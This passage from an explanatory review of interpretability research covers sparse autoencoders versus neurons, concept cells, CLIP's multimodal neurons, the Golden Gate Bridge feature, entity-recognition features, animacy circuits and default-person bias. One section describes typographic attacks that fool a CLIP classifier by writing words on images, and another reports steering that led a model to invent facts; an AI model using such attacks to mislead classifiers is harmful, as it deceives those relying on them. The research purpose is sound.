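and leaving the animal entry at zero whenever $u$ is active. The reconstruction is still perfect. But the animal entry now responds to parrots and carp and stays silent for elephants, and its strongest passages give no hint of the gap, because they contain only the animals that it does respond to. A researcher who deleted this entry to remove the concept of animals would leave the elephants in place.

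Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, point out that splitting and absorption make the learned features polysemantic too, which was the original complaint about neurons. One remedy is to treat a concept as the family of all the features that cover it. This helps with splitting, but it helps with absorption only if the researcher thinks to look for the specific features, and for a concept as open-ended as justice it's not obvious when the search would be complete.

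### Why a correct dictionary may not exist

A better dictionary would solve these problems only if a correct one exists, and the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq argues that it may not. He grants, for the sake of argument, that every feature is a single number and that the network can read each one off a direction. But he argues that it takes an extra assumption to conclude, as many people do, that an activation is the sum of all the features, each multiplied by its direction.

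His counterexample is a model with features for a thousand animals, all inside a subspace of only 50 dimensions. The axes of that subspace are attributes such as furriness, size and length of tail, and each animal's direction is a particular mixture of them. Some circuits read the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants. Others read an attribute, for instance to work out that a furry animal may bother a guest with allergies, and the size direction might also serve for houses and economies. The model uses all 1,050 features. But its activation is

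$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{1000} c_i f_i = \sum_{j=1}^{50} c'_j f'_j$$

where $f_i$ are the animal directions, $f'_j$ the attribute directions, and $c_i$ and $c'_j$ their strengths. Each sum is already the whole activation, so a dictionary with both sets of features at their proper strengths would rebuild $2a$.

The same thing happens with two attributes. Let grey be $(1, 0)$, large $(0, 1)$ and elephant $(0.7, 0.7)$. An elephant's activation can be written as 1 times elephant, or as 0.7 times grey plus 0.7 times large. Adding all three entries gives $(1.4, 1.4)$, twice the right answer. Halving every strength would fix the total, but then the entries would no longer hold the values that the model's circuits read. Choosing one set of features also has drawbacks. Animal features make the fact lookups look simple but give any circuit that reads size a thousand small connections, while attribute features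 make the lookups complicated.

Other researchers objected that "elephant" in this model is just shorthand for a set of attributes. They said a model with a real concept of elephants should be able to represent a tiny, furry, pink elephant with no trunk and tell it apart from a rabbit with the same attributes. Bushnaq replied that the model can add the tiny direction to the elephant direction, with interference of around $1/\sqrt{50}$, or 0.14, and circuits that store elephant facts will still respond. This seems to work for one or two unusual attributes, but with ten, the interference would be about $\sqrt{10/50}$, or 0.45, and the elephant would be getting hard to recognise.

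The model is imaginary, so the argument doesn't show how common this arrangement is in trained networks. It does suggest working in a different order, finding the circuits first and then checking which directions each one reads and writes.

Existing dictionaries also had a more practical problem, which was that inserting them into a language model worsened its predictions. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that with one of the best sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of the time inserted, a model usually predicted only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, broadly agreed but noted that it is difficult to convert worse predictions into an equivalent loss of computing power well.

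### Hierarchies, lattices and clouds

If a concept is a region, its shape and position might reflect how it relates to other concepts. Park and colleagues, whose work Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, summarises, model a category as a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners. They found that levels of a hierarchy correspond to right angles. In a suitably transformed space,

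$$v_{\text{animal}} \cdot (v_{\text{elephant}} - v_{\text{animal}}) = 0$$

Going from "animal" to "elephant" therefore adds a vector perpendicular to the animal direction. A model could make a text more specifically about elephants without making it more or less about animals.

Averaging can produce these right angles even where there is no structure. Suppose elephant, parrot and carp have the unrelated vectors $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and we take their average, $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13)$, as the vector for "animal". The difference between elephant and animal is $(\tfrac23, -\tfrac13, -\tfrac13)$, and its dot product with the animal vector is $\tfrac29 - \tfrac19 - \tfrac19 = 0$, so the two are at right angles. The same would hold for unrelated words such as elephant, teapot and Tuesday. Angles near 90° are therefore evidence of a hierarchy only to the extent that they are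 closer to 90° than the angles for nested groups of random words.

Xiong objects that polytopes define a category by its members and leave out the attributes that make something a member. The lattice hypothesis puts the attributes first. Each attribute $m$ has a direction $d_m$ and a threshold, and each threshold divides the space in two. After a shift that moves all the thresholds to zero, the concept with attributes $Y$ is the region

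$$R(Y) = \{\, h : h \cdot d_m \ge 0 \ \text{ for all } m \in Y \,\}$$

Adding an attribute to a concept shrinks its region, so "large grey animal" lies inside "large animal". Combining two concepts' attributes gives their overlap, or *meet*. The narrowest concept that covers both is their *join*. For elephants and mice, the join would be defined by the attributes they share. With these relations, the concepts form a lattice.

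Xiong tested this on five sets of concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. Three sets were physical (animals, plants and food) and two were abstract (events and cognition). The fit was better for the physical sets, but larger models improved it more for the abstract ones. Abstract concepts may be less like lists of attributes, or their attribute labels may have been worse, since GPT-4o both chose the attributes and decided which concepts had them. It is easy to ask whether a parrot can fly, but much less clear what to ask about a belief. Under either explanation, the test provides only decoding evidence.

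The activation for "elephant" differs between a zoo's annual report and the phrase "the elephant in the room", but both proposals also give each concept a fixed place. Research from July 2026 therefore treats a concept as a cloud of points, one for each context, and a change of context as something that moves the cloud. In six model families, context moved each concept differently, and the variation was related to how concrete the words were. The variation was also partly shared across models, since movements measured in one model predicted movements in others significantly better than chance, on concepts held out from the fit. A concept vector that averages over contexts may then be little more than the centre of a cloud, and a vector from one kind of prompt may be off-centre for another.

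### The 2026 case for neurons

Neurons came back into favour in 2026, partly because they avoid the choice of a dictionary. An MLP's output is a sum over its neurons,

$$\text{MLP}(h) = \sum_j n_j(h)\, w_j$$

where $n_j(h)$ is the activation of neuron $j$ and $w_j$ is a fixed vector. Each neuron adds its own vector to the residual stream, by an amount that depends on the input. Training the model fixes these vectors, so there is no second network to train and no reconstruction error.

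Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAE features on subject–verb agreement. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, had to continue phrases like "The athlete that the managers like" with a verb in the right number. They ranked units by their estimated effect on this choice, kept the top ones, and set all the others to their average activations. They then measured

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

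where $m$ is the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one, $M$ is the whole model, $C$ is the model with only the chosen units intact, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit averaged. About 200 neurons brought this close to 1, which made the neuron circuits as sparse as those built from SAE features. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's summed output, where the separate neurons are no longer visible. Switching to the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating effects closed the rest of the gap. Singular versus plural is about as simple as a concept gets, though, so this says little about how many neurons "justice" would need.

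In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire made a much broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had helped find some of the original evidence for superposition in Inception v1, but now thinks he misread it. He attributes that network's messy late layers to faults in its architecture. When he retrained it with ordinary improvements, at the same size and on the same data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions covering a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks stood for coarser concepts, with one neuron for many kinds of car, whereas superposition would predict that smaller networks bundle more unrelated things together.

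Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron *poles* (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He calls the audits behind these estimates preliminary and says the numbers depend on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one thing. He explains most of the apparent mixtures by *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron's job extends to related patterns during training. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

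Explanations like this are easy to produce after the fact, since almost any two things have something in common. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape found in both. If so, a V with no cat or car around it should activate the neuron, which can be tested. Chris Potts of Stanford called the post little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals.

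Goodfire's technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed in November. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts raised the model's prediction loss by 2.9%. AI agents described each neuron, and a judge model used the descriptions to distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. As with the GPT-2 descriptions, random text is an easy comparison because it contains few near misses. A harder test switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from its description, which reversed 73% of the recoverable damage. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

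In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" whether the answer is the password cracker John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron is polysemantic in what activates it but adds only one thing. Some of the disagreement between 2023 and 2026 may come from researchers starting to count what neurons add, rather than only what activates them.

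### The reply, and what would settle it

By contrast, the 2026 paper *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that even the neurons most closely tied to a concept were consistently polysemantic, with each concept occupying its own range of activation values. This may be compatible with Goodfire's results, which concern mainly the strongest activations. A neuron could represent one concept when it is strongly activated and others when it is weakly activated. The 92.2% experiment suggests that the weaker activations matter little to the overall loss, but the average loss could rise only slightly even if the model failed on a rare concept.

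The sparsity result also varies across models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each of those neurons is readable, 286,000 descriptions are too many for a person to read to understand one token.

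The best remaining argument for dictionaries is that a concept can be spread over many neurons even when each neuron has one job. Goodfire's 90% figure is only about whether a neuron has one job. The concept "elephant" could still be spread over 300 neurons that each have a clear job, such as adding "trunk" or "ivory". Shone and Dunlap found something like this for facts. Making a model get a fact wrong usually took changes to many neurons, though those neurons generally represented related concepts. An SAE entry or a difference-of-means vector could collect all those contributions in one place. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition-type compression in the residual stream, where the need for it is greater, but not among the neurons. If so, neurons could be the right units for the MLPs and directions the right units for the residual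 stream.

Practical tests so far don't clearly favour either side. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons. The chosen neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but steered models about as well as trained methods.

A more decisive experiment would fix a list of concepts in advance, from "African elephant" up to "justice". For each concept, researchers would use the same labelled examples to choose the best $k$ neurons and the best $k$ SAE entries. They would then remove each set separately and check on new texts whether the model had lost that concept but kept related ones. If neurons and SAE entries do equally well at every $k$, as they did for verb agreement, there is little reason to train an SAE. If a handful of entries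 can do what takes hundreds of neurons, and the gap widens as the concepts get broader, the SAE is capturing something that individual neurons don't.

The new texts should include unusual ones. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether Goodfire's descriptions would still work on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. The experiment also needs controls. One would be a network with random, untrained weights, because Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of such networks. The title refers to a study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in brain scans of a dead fish. Random mixtures of neurons would be another good control, because Szegedy and colleagues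 found in 2013 that single neurons in vision models were no easier to interpret than such mixtures.

Bushnaq's argument predicts a third outcome, in which the units that represent a concept depend on the task. Removing one set of units would make the model answer wrongly about what elephants eat, but making it answer wrongly about whether an elephant fits in a lift would require removing a different set.

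## Particular people, places and things

Some of the best-known evidence for an internal representation of a particular person comes from the human brain. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reports recordings from brain cells in eight people with severe epilepsy as they looked at pictures. Surgeons had implanted electrodes in their brains to find where their seizures began. One cell in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to the written words "Halle Berry". It responded to pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, but not to other pictures of Catwoman. A face and a written name look nothing alike, so visual similarity can't explain why the cell responded to both.

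Another recording came from a patient who mistook the Baha'i Temple for the Sydney Opera House. It showed a response to pictures of both buildings and to the words "Sydney Opera", but not to the words "Eiffel Tower". Visual similarity could explain the response to both buildings, but not the response to the words.

Such complete invariance was rare. The researchers recorded 993 units, each one cell or a few that the electrode couldn't separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, 51 to different views of the same person, animal or thing, and only 8 to both a person or thing and its name. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (2026) reported a larger share. Of 314 units that responded to exactly one picture, 86 also responded to the matching written name. Neuroscientists now call cells that respond this way *concept cells*.

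Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not conclude that the brain has one cell per person, because each cell probably responds to more things than they had time to show. Suppose each cell responded to just one of 10,000 things that a patient knows. The first session with each patient used about 94 pictures, so about nine cells, fewer than 1%, should have responded to any of them, but 132 did.

### CLIP's Spider-Man and Donald Trump neurons

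Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, reported similar neurons in CLIP's image encoder. Because they studied the image encoder, a neuron that "responds to a name" is one that responds to a picture of the written name. For each neuron, they looked at the dataset images that activated it most, used optimisation to generate an image that activated it strongly, and tested its response to pictures of English words. One neuron responded to photos of Spider-Man and of spiders, to comics and drawings of Spider-Man, and to the word "spider". By contrast, a face neuron in the older classifier Inception v1 responded to photos of faces but not much to drawings of them.

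CLIP's training encourages such neurons because it involves matching images to captions, and a photo and a drawing of Spider-Man are both likely to have his name in the caption. In *Neuron Interpretation* (2024), course notes written with David Bau, Sheridan Feucht calls the comparison with Halle Berry cells a little odd for this reason, but finds it surprising that some of these concepts end up in single neurons.

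CLIP has no dedicated neuron for most of the people it recognises. Donald Trump was the only person for whom Goh and colleagues found one in every CLIP model, probably because OpenAI collected the training data in 2019. To learn which images activate the neuron weakly, they hand-labelled about 650 images from across its whole range without seeing the activations. More than 90% of the images that activated it above 30 standard deviations from zero were related to Trump. Images with lower activations included ones of his associates Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. Rainbow flags and photos of Martin Luther King Jr. produced activations of about −4 or below.

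These labels show what a strong activation usually means, but not whether most pictures of Trump cause one. A neuron that responded only to one famous photo of him would pass the same test. So Goh and colleagues also searched the web for photos of eleven people giving speeches at a microphone. Trump's photos activated the neuron most, and its response to the others roughly followed how closely people associate them with him.

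### A person or a cluster of associations

Goh and colleagues describe CLIP's Trump neuron as a landscape of associations in which Trump is "simply the tallest peak". Whether the neuron represents Trump or the whole landscape depends on how the rest of CLIP uses it. If the next step ignored activations below 30 standard deviations, the neuron would work as a Trump detector. But the final steps of the image encoder are close to a weighted sum, so weak activations also affect the output. According to Goh and colleagues, the neuron's weak response to Pence is part of how CLIP represents Pence. The name "Trump neuron" therefore fits only the neuron's strongest responses. Switching the neuron off and checking whether CLIP gets worse at recognising Pence would test this directly. Cammarata has since described a similar neuron for the *Titanic*, which responds weakly to other voyages and to steam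 engines.

Concept cells can also respond to things associated with their main concept. The most famous one responded to pictures of Jennifer Aniston, and *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* notes that it also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. Such associations seem to be typical. De Falco, Ison and colleagues (2016) studied 261 units that responded to more than one picture in *Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web*. They measured how often the pictured people and places appeared together on the web, and found that pictures that activated the same unit were more closely associated than other pairs. The associations could also be personal. One unit responded to three of a patient's relatives and to two celebrities whom the patient connected with one of those relatives.

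The brain cells differ from CLIP's neurons in how strongly they respond to associated people. In *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020) presented each picture and name 30 times and found that the cells responded at about full strength or hardly at all. Most pairs of pictures of the same person produced indistinguishable responses. A cell that responds to two associated people responds about equally to both, so its activity alone can't show which of them the patient is looking at.

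What distinguishes the two people is the group of cells that each one activates. If a photo of Bill Clinton activated 1,000 cells, the overlaps that Rey and colleagues estimate would give roughly these numbers:

| Next stimulus | Cells from the first group that respond |
|---|---|
| Another photo of Bill Clinton | 800 |
| His written or spoken name | 400 |
| A photo of Hillary Clinton | 40 |
| A photo of the footballer Lionel Messi | fewer than 10 |

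A single unit can be ambiguous in both CLIP and the hippocampus, but for different reasons. A CLIP neuron that responds to one concept also responds, more weakly, to closely associated ones. In the hippocampus, the groups of cells that respond to two associated concepts overlap slightly. The comparison is uneven, though, because Rey and colleagues had only 35 responsive units and a few stimuli per patient, whereas Goh and colleagues could search millions of images for weak or strange responses.

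Some neuroscientists think many of these cells respond to appearance after all. *A neuronal code for object representation and memory* (2025) analysed 3,173 cells in the amygdala and hippocampus and reports that they respond to objects in particular regions of a space of visual features. If so, one cell might respond to two actors because they look alike. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, object that similar work on faces showed each picture only once and counted weak responses. They also describe a cell that responded to Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren but not to Sylvester Stallone, although all three appeared in *Rocky* films. They attribute this to an association learned from experience, which is plausible, but a cell that represented Rocky's opponents would respond in the same way.

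Cells that respond to written names are the hardest to explain with the visual account. They made up only 27% of the selective units in the 2026 sleep study, so each account could be right about different cells.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

CLIP also has neurons for places, which respond to place names, local architecture and the right part of an unlabelled world map. Every model that Goh and colleagues examined had a neuron for Australia, but some had none for the United Kingdom and seemed to represent it with one for Europe. The neuron for the United States usually stayed inactive when a narrower one, such as the West Coast neuron, applied. This looks a lot like feature absorption in sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but it occurs in the network's own neurons, so SAE training can't be the only cause of such gaps.

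OpenAI found no neuron for San Francisco, although CLIP could often recognise photos from the city and sometimes the neighbourhood. OpenAI suspected that the information lay along a direction in CLIP's activations, or in some more complicated shape. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) searched for directions in Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, and the largest, with about 34 million features, contained the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

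They tested this feature on the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. In every example, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature. By contrast, Goh and colleagues found no CLIP neurons that connected a word in a non-Latin script with its meaning. The bridge feature also responded to images of the bridge, even though the SAE's training data contained only text. This is good evidence of invariance in Claude itself, because the SAE could not have learned to connect the images with the words.

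Like the Trump neuron, the feature also responds weakly to related subjects. According to *Scaling Monosemanticity*, nearly all of its strongest activations occur on references to the bridge, while weaker ones also occur on references to similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks. The weak activations could mean that the model is less certain, that the subject is merely related, or that the SAE has separated the features imperfectly.

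*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that the name therefore describes only the extreme cases. Anthropic's own scoring method rates the bridge as irrelevant to a typical passage where the feature is active at all. Templeton and colleagues would reply that strong activations affect the model most. Suppose 900 activations have a strength of 0.1 and 100 have a strength of 5. The weak ones make up 90% of the cases but only about 15% of the total activation (90 of 590 units). The name is then reasonable for predicting large effects, but it would still mislead someone who used the feature to search for mentions of the bridge without setting a threshold.

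When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its highest normal value, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. In Anthropic's public demonstration, *Golden Gate Claude*, amplifying the feature made the model's answers focus on the bridge. We would expect a feature for the bridge to produce frequent mentions of it. The change in self-description is harder to interpret, because the activation was far above the range that ordinary text produces. We can't tell from either result what the feature does at the low activations that the critics asked about.

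### Known and unknown entities

A language model will process many names that it has learned nothing about. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features that distinguish these names from familiar ones, regardless of which person or thing the name refers to. They asked two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

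They then recorded SAE features at the last token of each name. For feature $j$ and entity type $t$, let $f$ be the share of names on which the feature is active. The score for detecting unknown entities is

$$s_{j,t} = f^{\text{unknown}}_{j,t} - f^{\text{known}}_{j,t}$$

and the researchers chose the feature whose lowest score across the four types was highest. For instance, a feature that scored 0.9 on players but 0.1 on songs would lose to one that scored 0.6 on everything. This favours features that transfer between types. The best ones were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-entity feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, and the unknown-entity feature on "Michael Joordan" and *20 Angry Men*.

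The causal test steered the chat version of the model on 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the unknown-entity direction raised refusals to nearly 100% for all four types of entity, and also made the model refuse to answer a question about a well-known player. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals slightly. The model had refused to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a made-up player, but invented facts about him after this steering.

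The added vector was about twice as long as the residual stream vector, so some of these effects could be general disruption. A second experiment avoided this problem by changing the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-entity direction. Refusals fell sharply, so the model seems to use this direction when it declines to answer. Part of the mechanism involves attention heads that normally copy facts from the name to the end of the prompt. These heads attend less to the name when the unknown-entity direction is strong. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

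It is less clear whether the features track knowledge or just familiarity with a name. Famous players' names appear often in training data, and "Michael Joordan" is both unfamiliar and unknown. Ferrando and colleagues also tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, but new titles are mostly unfamiliar as well as unknown. A better test would use names that appear often with few facts attached, such as news photographers' names, which appear mainly in picture credits. If the known-entity feature responds to these names, it could make the model more likely to make up an answer.

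### Typographic attacks

The Spider-Man neuron responds to both a picture and a word, which is useful when the two agree. Goh and colleagues also tested images in which the text and the picture conflict. When they wrote "pizza" in eight places on a photo of a chihuahua, a classifier built on CLIP changed its top answer from "Chihuahua" to "pizza", to which it assigned a probability of 83.7%. They call this a *typographic attack*. It can also work with a handwritten label stuck to a real object.

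In a larger test on 1,000 images, the word "trash" made the classifier answer "waste container" 95.4% of the time. "Shark" produced "great white shark" in 62.2% of cases, "meow" produced "Siamese cat" in 46.5%, and a row of dollar signs produced "piggy bank" in 36.4%. The writing changed only about 7–8% of the pixels. Goh and colleagues searched for text that would work well, so a randomly chosen word would probably succeed less often.

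"Meow" and the dollar signs are the most informative cases because neither is the name of the wrong answer. OpenAI attributes the piggy-bank errors to a finance neuron that responds to piggy banks and dollar signs. The researchers had found this attack by looking at what activates the neurons, so the explanation had already led to a successful prediction. Switching the neuron off and repeating the attack would provide stronger evidence.

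These errors show a drawback of invariance. A neuron that responds in the same way to a pizza and to the word "pizza" can't indicate whether the picture contains a pizza. That may matter little for matching images to captions, since the caption of a photo of a pizza sign could well mention pizza, but it matters a great deal for identifying objects. CLIP retains some of the distinction because it also has neurons that respond to the look of written text, but the classifiers evidently didn't use them well enough to discount the misleading word.

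People have a milder version of this problem. In the Stroop test, they are slower and make more mistakes when naming the colour of the word "green" printed in red. CLIP, which can't spend more time on harder images, made many errors on the same task. The responses of human concept cells also depend partly on whether a person is shown in a picture or as a written name. Rey and colleagues compared pairs of stimuli that activated the same cell. The timing of the response differed significantly for 8% of pairs of pictures of the same person, but for 44% of pairs made up of a picture and the written name.

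## "Person" and "people" as general categories

A model with neurons or features for named individuals may still lack a concept of a person in general. The word "person" has at least four relevant meanings, and a model could represent some of them without the others:

- A *human being* is a member of the species.
- An *animate agent* is something alive or sentient that can act on purpose. Dogs are animate agents, and so are most characters in fairy tales.
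- *Grammatical person* is a role in a conversation: "I" for the speaker, "you" for the listener, and "she", "it" or "they" for everyone and everything else.
- The *default person* is whoever comes to mind, or appears in the picture, when nobody has specified what the person is like.

A peanut that says "I'm in love" is an animate agent and speaks in the first person, but it isn't human, and hardly anyone asked to draw a typical person would draw a peanut. The law treats a corporation as a person, and a corporation sues, apologises and writes "we" in its advertisements, although it is neither alive nor human. A crowd consists of human beings but is not itself a human being, and English speakers call it "it" or "they".

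A probe that separates sentences about teachers from sentences about stones could be detecting that teachers are human, that they are animate, or that they go with "she" rather than "it". Grammatical person would be easy to test on its own, by checking that a model continues "I" with "am" and "the peanut" with "is". But a model could pass that test without representing whether the peanut is alive.

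### A peanut in love

English rarely marks animacy directly. Animacy shows up mostly in which words go together. For example, people and dogs can sleep or want things, but stones can't. A language model could learn animacy at the *type level*, as a list of nouns that are usually animate (sailors) or usually not (peanuts). At the *token level*, it would instead track whether a particular peanut in a particular story is animate.

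Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2023), in *When Language Models Fall in Love*, tested ten models from the GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA families on stories from earlier studies of human brain responses. They measured how unexpected a word $w$ was with its surprisal:

$$\text{surprisal}(w) = -\log_2 p(w \mid \text{context})$$

Language models can adapt to stories that treat an object as a person, such as one in which a nurse talks to an oar that has been in a boating accident. This adaptation can be measured with surprisal, which is higher for less probable words (a word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits). The object's surprisal was much higher than a human character's at the first mention, but the two were nearly the same by the third. People adapt in the same way, though only the largest models closed the gap as completely as people do.

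Repetition alone makes a word easier to predict, so another experiment measured how well the models predicted a new word at the end of each story. After several sentences about a talking diamond, the models gave "The diamond was quite foolish" a higher probability than "The diamond was quite valuable". Without the story, they gave the second sentence a higher probability.

A model might still manage this by following the cartoonish tone and ignoring the diamond. Hanna and colleagues therefore reduced the context to a single verb, as in "The chair spoke and began to". They compared each model's next-word probabilities with those after "The chair began to" and after the same phrase with a human subject. In every model, adding the verb moved the probabilities closer to those for the human subject, but the effect varied a lot between sentences. For a kilt that had commented, the most likely next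 word was "walk", but for a telephone that had sighed, it was still "ring".

### The animacy circuit

These experiments measured only the models' predictions. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, July 2026) looked for the internal parts responsible for such predictions in GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B. The study used minimal pairs, which are prompts that differ in one word. "The victim was examined by the" calls for someone like a detective, while "The victim was blinded by the" fits something like an explosion. GPT 5.4 suggested the nouns and verbs, the researchers checked them by hand, and another model removed implausible sentences. This left 9,532 pairs that suited all four models' vocabularies.

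Neither sentence has one correct ending, so Punzo and colleagues compared two lists of 400 to 450 nouns each. The animate list $A$ contained only words for people, such as "officer" and "farmer". The inanimate list $I$ contained artefacts, substances, events and the like. For a sentence $x$, they calculated the average logit difference, where a logit is the model's score for a word before the scores become probabilities:

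$$m(x) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\text{logit}(a \mid x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I}\text{logit}(i \mid x)$$

A model passed a pair if $m$ was positive after "examined" and negative after "blinded". Guessing would pass 25% of pairs, and the models passed 45–50%. The search for a circuit used only pairs that the model had passed, so the results explain how the models succeed but not why they often fail.

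The researchers tested a set of connections by patching them, which means copying their signals from the "examined" run into the "blinded" one. Faithfulness, the measure from the verb-agreement study, is here the share of the difference in $m$ that patching restores. Suppose $m$ is 0.5 after "examined" and −0.4 after "blinded", a difference of 0.9. If patching raises the second value to 0.365, it has restored 0.765 of that difference, or 85%. Qwen 3 reached 85% with 1.74% of its connections, while the other models needed 7–13%. These circuits are larger than those that researchers have found for simpler tasks, such as naming a country's capital.

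The models also depend on a small core of each circuit. When Punzo and colleagues disabled the 20 most important connections, faithfulness fell below 10% in all four models, and disabling other groups of 20 did much less damage. The verbs' vectors already differ by animacy before the first layer processes them. The first MLP seems to prepare this information for later MLPs, which turn it into higher scores for one list or the other.

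Punzo and colleagues then changed the sentences, the nouns or both. The new sentences came from an existing grammar test, and the new endings were names of people and of inanimate things. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with only the original circuit.

| Model | New sentences, same nouns | Same sentences, names | New sentences and names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 95 | 69 | 5 |
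| Llama 3.2 3B | 91 | 89 | 17 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70 | 83 | 47 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 33 | 79 | 52 |
| Range for the full models | 84–92 | 100 | 84–94 |

The 5% in the last column is oddly low, even for a complete failure of transfer. The new sentences resembled "Amanda was respected by some", where the right ending is always animate, so a circuit that ignored animacy and chose at random should score about 50%. GPT-2's circuit must have favoured inanimate endings almost every time. It may still have responded to the verbs but lacked some other part of the model that keeps the average scores of the two lists in balance.

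It is also unclear whether the circuit tracks animate agents or only human beings. All the animate nouns were words for people, so a circuit for either concept would have passed the tests. Neither list included animals or groups, although a dog can chase a victim and a committee can examine one. Sentences like "The postman was chased by the" could distinguish the two concepts. If the circuit raises the score of "dog" as well as "officer", it tracks animacy, but if it raises only "officer", it tracks something closer to humanity. A version with the talking peanut would show whether the same circuit handles token-level animacy.

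### The default person in text

Linguists call a category *unmarked* when speakers treat it as the default and don't mention it, and *marked* when they point it out. For example, "male nurse" marks the nurse's gender, while "nurse" leaves it unmarked. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have extended this idea from grammar to social groups, where dominant identities such as whiteness often go unnamed.

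*Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) tests whether CLIP, which matches pictures with text, matches photos of white faces better with "a photo of a person" or "a photo of a white person". The caption that doesn't mention race matched better for 51%, 54% and 33% of the photos in three datasets. For other groups, the caption without race matched better less often, most clearly in two of the datasets.

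*Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men* (Bailey, Williams and Cimpian, 2022) is the largest study of which gender text treats as the default for a person. It used word vectors trained on 630 billion words from the web with fastText, a program that gives each word one fixed vector based on the words around it. The study compared 30 words for people, such as "person", "somebody" and "humanity", with 36 words for men and 38 for women. The words for people were closer to the words for men. The average difference in cosine similarity was about 0.017, or 0.465 standard deviations, which is a medium-sized effect. Earlier work found a link between science and men that was more than twice as strong, with an effect size of 1.24.

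Bailey and colleagues found the same pattern after removing words such as "he" and "man", which could have caused it because English writers have long used them for people of unknown gender. Words for men also did not appear significantly more often in the text than words for women. The result held with a different set of word vectors and in a collection of biomedical writing.

They also predicted that, if men are the default, words for men should appear in similar contexts to words for all sorts of personal traits, while words for women should be closer to traits that people consider feminine. They found this asymmetry in two lists of traits and a list of verbs. Words for women were closer to feminine traits like "compassionate" than to masculine ones like "brave", whereas words for men were about equally close to both.

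A fixed word vector summarises how people use a word. A transformer computes a new vector for "person" in each sentence, and that vector could be more or less skewed toward men than the fixed one. So the study shows that the kind of text used to train language models contains a male default, but it does not show that the models keep it.

### The default person in pictures

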